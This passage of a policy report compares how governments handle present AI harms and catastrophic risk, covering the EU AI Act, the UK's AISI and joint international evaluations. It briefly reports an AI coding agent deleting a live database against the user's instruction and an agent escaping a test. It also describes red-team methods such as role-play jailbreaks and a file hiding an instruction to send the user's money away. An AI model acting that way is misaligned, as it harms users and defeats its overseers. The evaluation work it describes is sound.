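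However, problems that share a cause may need different remedies. The bank could replace its software with a simple formula that a regulator can check by hand, which would help its customers but wouldn't teach anyone anything about frontier models. In another example, from Swoboda and colleagues, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might expect that to achieve nothing.

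Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blame some of the quarrel on the words "near-term" and "long-term", which mix up four questions. How advanced are the AI systems in question? How soon would they affect people? How certain are the effects? How extreme could they be? The answers don't always go together:

| Harm | Capabilities | Timing of impact | Certainty | Extremity |
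|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual deepfake of a teenager | Existing | Immediate | Well documented | Severe for the victim |
| Biased lending that deepens inequality | Existing | Builds up over decades | Long-term effects unclear | Could affect millions of people |
| A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help | Existing or slightly better | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Could kill millions of people |
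| Loss of control over AI | Much more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Could include extinction |

"Near-term" describes the deepfake and "long-term" describes loss of control, but neither label fits biased lending or the pandemic. The labels can also make people argue about the wrong thing. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two disagreed instead about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

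Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions help people find where they disagree, but a minister would still have to weigh certain harm to thousands of people against a small chance of harm to everyone. The two researchers acknowledge that people dispute even the judgements needed to place a problem on these scales.

The two sides may be able to work together without settling their disagreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Countries with very different beliefs adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. In AI policy, one campaigner might want limits on AI-generated propaganda because it deceives voters now, and another because people who can't agree on basic facts would respond badly to an emergency. Politicians are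 more likely to listen to them if they campaign together. Stix and Maas contrast biologists, who agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at a conference in 1975, with nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced their political influence.

Such agreements can break down over details, as Stix and Maas themselves warn. For example, both sides might support independent audits of AI companies but disagree about whether a regulator with money for only ten auditors should have them check for discrimination or for help with making pathogens. A law that just requires "responsible" audits only postpones that disagreement. Some critics would not join such an alliance at all. Sætra and Danaher note that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics, a view that leaves little room for compromise.

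The philosopher Kasirzadeh questions whether a catastrophe must arrive suddenly. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse. In her main example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have left people distrustful and institutions weak. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

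Present harms such as fraud and disinformation may add to catastrophic risk by eroding the trust and institutions a country needs to recover from shocks. Suppose a country suffers ten serious cyberattacks and has a 99% chance of recovering from each. The chance that at least one causes a collapse is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If distrust and weak institutions lower the chance of recovery to 95%, the chance of a collapse from the same attacks rises to about 40%. On this view, work to reduce fraud and disinformation is also work on catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues similarly that present AI can make other disasters more likely or more severe, but leaves estimates of how likely this is to later research.

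The theory's main weakness is that nobody knows the real numbers. Societies have survived wars, depressions and long periods of distrust. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed, and that governments could monitor how harms interact. But almost any harm might contribute to a collapse. Without some idea of which harms contribute most, a government can't use the theory to choose between a unit for voice fraud and one for biased hiring.

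### Public concern

None of these arguments shows whether talk of catastrophe has hurt efforts against present harms. It could make the public worry less about those harms, lead governments to spend less money and time on them, or lead to measures against catastrophe that make those harms worse.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how these narratives affect public concern, run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New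 York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those. In the third experiment, all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

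One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold, which the drop narrowly missed. In the third experiment, which was larger, the ratings rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The figures imply that any drop was probably less than 0.2 points.

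The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to present harms, but they cannot show what years of such coverage might do. The participants were volunteers from a paid survey website, balanced for politics and gender but not necessarily typical in other ways. More importantly, critics such as Riedl worry about funders and regulators, whom the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" distract from present problems.

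### Money, staff and laws

Whether two causes compete for money depends partly on where the money comes from. If a regulator moves £3 million from discrimination cases to tests for biological weapons, the people facing discrimination lose, but they may lose nothing if the money comes from the defence budget. AISI receives £66 million a year, which a finance ministry might never have offered to a body that investigates unfair hiring.

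Some specialists are also hard to move between work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms. An employment lawyer can't judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work. The two kinds of work compete more for people with general skills, such as an engineer who can get past a chatbot's safeguards. She could spend the week testing whether the chatbot will give advice on nerve agents or whether it will produce sexual images of children.

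The available figures don't show work on present harms collapsing. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction risk from AI, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 conference papers on ethics and 2,874 on safety, plus 609 that combined the two. But nobody can observe how much the foundation would have given, or how many ethics papers researchers would have written, if nobody had talked about extinction.

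Most American state AI laws concern present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies. Legislatures passed 20 of them, only two of which dealt with frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), which uses a broader count, reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois legislators had passed a bill on frontier safety, and Connecticut had adopted only a narrow protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

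Counting laws can mislead, because a weak law counts as much as a strong one. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024, then cut it back heavily before the middle of 2026. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of this approach. The EU has delayed most of its rules on high-risk systems, but not incident reporting for the most capable models.

Critics of talk about catastrophic risk would expect this pattern, but it has other explanations. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but it spared laws on child safety. Babwah Brennen thinks this pressure may have helped shift states towards protecting children and consumers. The pressure came from opposition to regulation, and the administration has also opposed state laws on frontier models. In Congress, AI bills of every kind had stalled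 by mid-September 2026.

Present harms and catastrophic risks inevitably compete for some of the same money, so governments need a way to divide a budget. Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation rates each risk by likelihood and impact and responds in proportion. They give the example of a chemical company that has to prevent spills today while preparing for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable. The company does both, and nobody treats its long-term planning as a distraction from preventing spills.

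Choosing between present harms and catastrophic risk is difficult because the better choice can depend on small differences in probability. Suppose a government has £1 million to spend, and hiring more fraud investigators would prevent £3 million of losses. If more tests for dangerous biological abilities would reduce the chance of a £10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%, they would be worth £10 million on average, and the government should fund the tests. If they would reduce the chance only to 0.99%, they would be worth £1 million, and hiring the investigators would be better. Nobody can measure the effect of a testing programme precisely enough to distinguish these cases, but officials could publish the estimate they used so that critics on either side could challenge it.

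### Measures that help with one harm and worsen another

Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections, for example, can cover both an engineer who reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm and one who reports that an agent has escaped from a test. Other measures involve a conflict between the two aims that a larger budget would not remove.

An AI company can scan its users' conversations to catch people who want help with a weapon. The same scanning exposes people who ask about an illness or an abusive partner, and a government could demand the records. Kasirzadeh includes surveillance among the harms that could accumulate into a catastrophe, so scanning meant to prevent a sudden disaster could contribute to a slow one. Companies can limit the damage by scanning only for a few specific dangers and quickly deleting everything else.

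Deleting records can hinder investigations. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in about eight weeks afterwards, by searching old records. If a privacy law required companies to delete all agents' logs after 30 days, investigators might be unable to reconstruct a similar break-in by a customer's agent. Legislators could let companies keep records of what an agent did to outside systems longer than records of what its user wrote.

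Restricting open-weight models creates a similar conflict. It would keep attackers from removing a dangerous model's safeguards, but it would also stop independent researchers from examining the model closely for bias and leave its users dependent on the company that runs it. The restriction is easier to justify for a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests than for every model above a certain size.

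In the United States, the largest side effect could come from a federal law on frontier models. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want it to override state laws, which is called preemption. Babwah Brennen warns that strong preemption would severely disrupt what the states have done. If the clause covered all rules on AI models, it might cancel state requirements that companion chatbots tell users they are not human and deal with talk of self-harm, and children would lose that protection. Congress could prevent this by overriding only state rules on the same subjects as the federal law, such as safety frameworks and audits for frontier developers.

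## How institutions divide work on present harms and catastrophic risk

A government can organise its work on present harms and catastrophic risk in three ways. It can give both tasks to one body, create separate bodies for them, or have a central technical body lend staff and tools to the regulators that already oversee sectors such as medicine, finance and broadcasting. Most governments mix these designs. South Korea is closest to the first and the United States to the second, while the EU combines elements of all three.

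### Three designs

Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot stops following its rules when a user asks it to play a character in a novel. In character, it gives advice on nerve agents and encourages a user's suicidal thoughts.

If one body handles both present harms and catastrophic risk, a tester who finds a problem can tell a colleague who works on consumer harm the same afternoon. They can test the same copy of the model and send the developer one letter about both kinds of problems. But the director has to divide the staff's time, and work with a deadline, such as testing a model that comes out in 30 days, can easily crowd out work that usually has none, such as studying how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

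Separate bodies protect the study of present harms, because nobody can move the consumer body's staff to weapons tests in a busy month. However, the security testers may never tell the consumer body about a flaw they find. They would record it as a chemical weapons risk, and the consumer body might learn of the danger to suicidal users months later, from a bereaved family. A duty to pass on relevant findings would help, but someone with security clearance would have to remove the secret details first.

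In the third design, sector regulators keep their legal powers and borrow people who can test models. A health regulator worried about a therapy chatbot might ask for two testers for three weeks. The testers would try the role-playing trick several thousand times, and the regulator's clinicians would judge the answers. The regulator would then decide whether to order changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, shows what a sector regulator can contribute. Rost reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. It publishes summaries of its decisions and can recall devices. But most of these devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI, which produces text or images. Borrowed testers would be most useful for generative AI products.

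A shared pool also needs fewer testers. If eight regulators each need a tester one week in four, hiring separately would take eight people. A pool of four could meet every request in about 97% of weeks, provided that the requests are independent. They would not be independent after a major incident, when all eight regulators might ask for testers at once and the central body would want its own staff back. The government could reserve a fixed share of the testers' time for the regulators, so that urgent work on new models doesn't always come first.

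### Purpose, reach and capacity

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) sets out three choices in designing a public institution for AI: its purpose, its geographical reach and its capacity. The paper came out two years before governments began to test frontier models, but these choices explain much of how the three designs differ.

An institution can combine several roles. A coordinator gets other bodies to work together, an analyser draws conclusions from information, a developer drafts policies, and an investigator checks whether companies and public bodies follow the rules. AISI is mainly an analyser. The EU AI Office is an investigator that can also impose fines, though Stix suggests a government might prefer to give that power to a different body.

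Combining roles in one body saves the time that separate bodies would spend keeping each other informed. A body that wrote a rule also knows what complying with it involves, though it may be slow to admit that the rule doesn't work. Stix adds that a large institution may find it harder to adapt to new problems than a network of smaller ones. An investigator with a broad remit may also have to justify each inquiry, and has a less clear idea of what it can examine than one with a narrow remit.

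How large an area a regulator should cover depends on the product. A company sells the same frontier model in all 27 EU countries, so it makes sense to test it once for all of them. A Danish town's software for assessing benefit claims affects people in that town, and a Danish regulator will know the welfare rules the software has to apply.

Capacity means equipment and people. Stix argues that governments need some technical skill of their own, because otherwise companies become the only source of information about what the technology can do. Outside experts and borrowed testers don't fully solve this problem, because someone inside government has to know what to ask them. A broadcasting regulator with no technical staff might ask whether a chatbot is safe for children, when it needs to ask how often the chatbot discusses self-harm with a user who says she is 13.

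Stix warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist. AISI is a partial exception, because ministers changed its name and narrowed its remit only 15 months after they founded it. They could do so easily because no statute sets out its duties.

### One law and many enforcers in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. It sets duties for general-purpose models, bans some practices, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications.

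The EU AI Office supervises frontier AI models, while national market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can examine a developer's documents, data and source code, and impose penalties. Cullen International's *All you need to know about the new AI Act* (2024) explains that data protection authorities must also have powers over some high-risk systems, such as those for policing, migration and biometrics.

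In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for more systems. Under the amended *Art. 75 AI Act*, these include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Member states kept responsibility for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

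| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Google's latest Gemini model | The EU AI Office |
| A CV-sorting tool that Google builds on Gemini | The EU AI Office supervises Google; national authorities supervise employers that use the tool |
| A CV-sorting tool that a French start-up builds on Gemini | The French authority |
| AI in a medical scanner | National authorities |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | The national financial supervisor |
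| A recruitment tool that the Commission itself uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

A rejected job applicant probably won't know which model the employer's software uses or who built the software. The authorities therefore have to pass cases to each other. If the French authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about Gemini, the AI Office must respond within 30 days with any information it considers relevant. If a national authority suspects a system that only the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office has four months to answer and can decline if it gives reasons.

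The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities.

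European standards bodies missed deadlines for standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By the time of that update, they had published one of the standards. The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, because companies could follow the code of practice, which experts had drafted in under a year. The Commission had not requested formal standards for these models.

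The delay will last longer for many products, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. For example, a company could start selling a CV-sorting tool to private employers in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the AI Act are largely cosmetic and that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so applying them 16 months later does not solve the problem. People who want stricter protection can also object to the delay, since job applicants have to wait for safeguards that legislators agreed on in 2024.

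The EU has postponed only some of its work on present harms. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers apps that create sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The law that introduced this ban also delayed the high-risk rules.

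Enforcement is thinly staffed at both levels. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In early August, Denmark still had no national supervisor to receive complaints (B.T., 2026, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*). Danes could complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but had no equivalent national route to complain about a local start-up's hiring tool.

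The European AI Board, where member states meet, is meant to keep these enforcers consistent. Its September agenda included both recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). Discussing the two together is useful, but a board that meets occasionally can't make up for missing inspectors.

### What AISI kept and what it left to others

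When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, set up a team on criminal misuse, and one of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

AISI has continued to study other present harms. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK, in which a third had used AI for emotional support in the previous year and 4% did so every day. The institute also studied an online forum for users of AI companions and found that some described withdrawal symptoms when the service went down.

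AISI's researchers have also studied persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

AISI's focus therefore includes some present harms as well as catastrophic risk. It can study a chatbot that misleads a woman into changing her vote, but hiring software that ranks her below a man with the same CV falls outside its focus. The word "security" only partly explains this division. Bias and free speech were also politically contentious, and an institute that avoids them is less likely to lose its funding when the government changes.

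Other British bodies deal with what AISI leaves out. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, including rules on automated decisions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and must consider freedom of expression when doing so. The Financial Conduct Authority covers banks and insurers. These three and the competition regulator coordinate through a joint forum.

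The Equality and Human Rights Commission handles discrimination. It helped fund a claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to the Uber Eats app after its automated face checks failed to recognise him. He received a payment from the company in 2024. A case like this helps one person and warns other companies, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails. AISI has the staff to measure that, but the work is outside its remit.

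AISI could share its testing methods instead of lending its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help set requirements for private testing firms. The UK's national accreditation body could then certify firms that meet them. They focus on critical infrastructure, but the same arrangement could produce certified testers for hiring software. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

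### Separate bodies in the United States and one ministry in South Korea

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre examines models for national security risks, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states act on harm to consumers. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and obtained a five-year ban on the company using the technology for surveillance. In 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

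State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI to hospitals and had allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of its products. State enforcement can also continue when federal policy changes. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy, but a state could still bring its own case against a similar product.

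The weak point is the connection between the testing centre and these enforcers. The centre has no statutory duty to tell the FTC or a state if it finds that a popular chatbot's safeguards are easy to get past. The FTC would probably have to find the problem itself, usually after a complaint.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, as Qiao and colleagues note. It gives the Ministry of Science and ICT most of the work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. The ministry enforces duties for "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and lending, and safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The country's AI Safety Institute is part of a state research institute under that ministry, so its testers work for the body that enforces the law.

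The ministry is also responsible for helping South Korea's AI industry grow, so it may hesitate to find fault with Korean models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines. South Korea has a separate privacy regulator, and DeepSeek followed its advice in February 2025 by suspending downloads of its app there.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

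Whichever design a government chooses, someone has to decide what kind of attention each risk needs. Qiao and colleagues propose a grid with two dimensions. Urgency is higher when harm already happens often, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Potential consequences are greater when harm could reach many people, last a long time or be hard to reverse. Each combination calls for a different response. Applied to four cases, the grid gives these results:

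| Case | Urgency | Potential consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | High | Usually limited to each victim | Rapid response |
| Job loss | Lower, because it builds up over years | Widespread | Long-term monitoring |
| Help with biological weapons | High, because there may be little time to intervene | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment |
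| A chatbot gives a shop's opening hours wrongly | Low | Small and easy to correct | Routine management |

Banks, phone companies and the police need to share fraud reports quickly, warn the public and help victims recover their money. The FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which criminals imitated the voices of senior US officials to get access to accounts, information or money. If criminals used a cloned voice to get into a power company's control room, the consequences could be much larger and would need a different response.

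Governments need statistics more than investigators to deal with job loss. Qiao and colleagues cite research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. About 94% of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, so the figures do not yet prove that AI caused the fall, but they are a reason to keep monitoring employment and prepare retraining.

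A model that might help someone make biological weapons should be tested before release, and bad results should lead to stronger safeguards or a delay. This case also shows a weakness in the grid, which doesn't rate likelihood separately. It would treat a model that makes a pandemic slightly more likely the same as one that makes it much more likely, because the consequences would be the same and officials would have equally little time. Officials also need at least a rough estimate of likelihood, or every imaginable catastrophe will qualify for the most expensive response.

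A shop that lists the wrong opening hours can correct them after a customer complains. Qiao and colleagues recommend reviewing routine errors again when a system's use grows substantially, when the system enters a high-impact setting, or when similar incidents accumulate. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes. An assistant that could only suggest code might have made a similar mistake without damaging anything.

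The grid has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could place the same risk differently. It is more useful for assigning work than for ranking causes. Police forces and banks are good at rapid response, labour ministries at monitoring jobs, and technical institutes at testing models. A coordinator could watch for cases that need to move from one team to another, such as a voice fraud that reaches a power station, and make sure the new team takes over before the old one stops work.

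### Tools that serve both tasks

Bodies that work on different harms can share many of their tools. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. The program sends a model tasks, records the answers and scores them, and it works equally well whether the tasks involve questions about pathogens or job applications.

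For example, testers could give a hiring model 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, one typically British and one typically Nigerian. Suppose the model treats 870 pairs alike. In 90 pairs it recommends only the applicant with the British name, and in 40 it recommends only the one with the Nigerian name. An unbiased model would split these 130 cases about evenly, and chance would usually produce a difference of about 11 (the square root of 130). The actual difference is 50, which is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

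Teams working on present harms and catastrophic risk can also easily share tests of safeguards. The EU's new ban covers a system that wasn't designed to make sexual deepfakes if it foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable protections. Refusal training and filters can count as such protections, and developers also use them to block advice on weapons. A team that knows how to bypass them in one of these areas can soon learn to do so in the other.

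Access to models is harder to share than software. Testers who check whether a model could help someone build weapons usually want a version without safeguards, while bias testers want the finished product with the settings a real employer uses. The EU can require companies to provide both. In Britain, companies give AISI access voluntarily and might withdraw it if AISI passed its findings to a regulator that could fine them. AISI could instead show regulators how to run a test on the public version. They would learn less about the model, but the test wouldn't use confidential access.

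Incident reports serve work on both present harms and catastrophic risk if one office receives them and sends each to the right specialists. Under the amended AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents to the office, which then informs the national authority. Press reports are a poor substitute because journalists rarely hear about near misses inside a laboratory. The OECD counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, but some of that rise may reflect greater press interest.

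Whistleblowers can reveal those near misses or report that a company has hidden evidence of bias, and the AI Office has one confidential channel for both. That channel could help with a problem raised by Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

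### Tools that serve only one

Classified tests can help governments judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they are almost no use to a victim of discrimination, who needs evidence that she can show to a court and that her opponent can challenge. A consumer body that relied on secret tests couldn't tell customers what it found, and so would lose one of its main ways of changing companies' behaviour. Classified testing also requires secure rooms and security clearances, which a study of hiring software doesn't need, so it makes sense to keep classified testing in a separate unit even when one body does both kinds of work.

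A person whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job or a loan may need compensation or a new decision, and a testing institute can provide neither. The EU's AI Act lets her complain to a regulator but doesn't entitle her to damages. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. She therefore has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination, and on courts or equality bodies that may know little about AI.

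Technical bodies could help by testing common products and publishing the results. Under Britain's Equality Act, once a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Few applicants could afford to test an employer's software with 1,000 pairs of CVs, but any of them could show a tribunal a published report of such a test.

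## How countries share the work of evaluation

A published test of hiring software can help job applicants in Nairobi as much as those in London. But most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model and could not build one quickly. They can rely on other countries' results, divide the work with partners, or create an international body to do some of it. So far, governments have mostly tried to divide the work, through a network of ten members that has published three joint tests.

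### Why most countries cannot test alone

American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so a government elsewhere can usually get access to an unreleased one only if a foreign company agrees. Skilled testers are also scarce.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluator needs freedom to choose its methods and publish the results, the means to run and repeat tests, and lasting funding. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and finds that most lacked at least one of these. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, combined computing credits from five sources, each with a time limit and a separate application. A company that provides such credits can decline to renew them if it dislikes a team's findings.

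Some useful testing is cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition, ran one study with about 20 hours of processor time that an American foundation paid for. Testing whether a frontier model can take over a computer network costs far more and requires rarer skills. A government can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but it usually gets them no earlier than everyone else.

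### How prepared 24 countries are

Qiao and colleagues' report for the World Internet Conference covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers used laws, official websites, company documents and other public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had a national AI safety institute. Based on the answers, they graded each country on 22 topics in six areas, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. They described an S or an A as "relatively stable arrangements".

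A country gets a B for red-teaming if its institutions have published attacks on specific models, and an A if they have also published tests of complete systems or agents. An S also requires arrangements for assessing safety before deployment.

| Area | Share of countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds; laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
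| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half; red-teaming and audits: under 40%; controls on deployment: about a fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: over 40%; reporting incidents and near misses: about a quarter |
| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting risks: about two-thirds; responding to incidents and reviewing them: about 40% |
| Accountability | Rules for AI agents: about a third; dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users: about a quarter |
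| International coordination | Joining international bodies: more than half; notifying other countries and holding joint exercises: under 30% |

Only about six of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Countries did best at tasks that ministries already know how to do, such as writing standards and attending international meetings. Red-teaming needs specialists, tools and steady funding. Richer countries were better prepared overall, but the three poorest did about as well as the upper-middle-income group.

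Chinese researchers did most of the writing. The drafting group came from two Chinese universities, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the conference's staff, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was one of the three leaders. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, and Huawei, which develop AI models, also contributed. The team published no overall scores or rankings, so it did not have to rank China against the United States.

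Public documents can show that a country has a reporting law, but they rarely show whether companies obey it. Qiao and colleagues partly address this by requiring evidence of action, such as a penalty, for some of the top grades. They cannot give credit for secret work, so the American testing centre, which stopped publishing most of its evaluations in June 2026, could test more models and still appear less active. The grades also count tests that companies publish, so the United States and China get credit for developers' work that their governments may be unable to check. The data ends on 31 August 2026, before Australia announced its plan for compulsory reporting.

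### The network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network dropped "Safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

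| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models working as agents |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

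The first exercise was mainly about method. According to what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the three teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers could be, which let them discuss how differences in these choices affected their results. They also used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to learn how to make them work together.

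*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which used about 700 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get past safeguards. The members produced more than 6,000 new translations. Models handled the prompts slightly less safely in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the instructions anyway, which a team testing only in English would have missed.

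Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese one twice, and found the results consistent enough to rely on a single run for each language. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that changed the results. Some annotators were also inconsistent, revising their judgements when they saw the same prompt again.

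The third exercise tested agents on 156 tasks per language. In one kind of task, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller one between 14% and 35%. In the earlier test of chatbots, the best results were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly, so the low scores exaggerate the danger.

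Two other models also marked the agents' work. One model's marks differed from the human markers' on 15–36% of the 156 tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23–41%. The gap was largest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the models' marks were usually too lenient. In one case, the models classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human markers also disagreed with each other on some tasks, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

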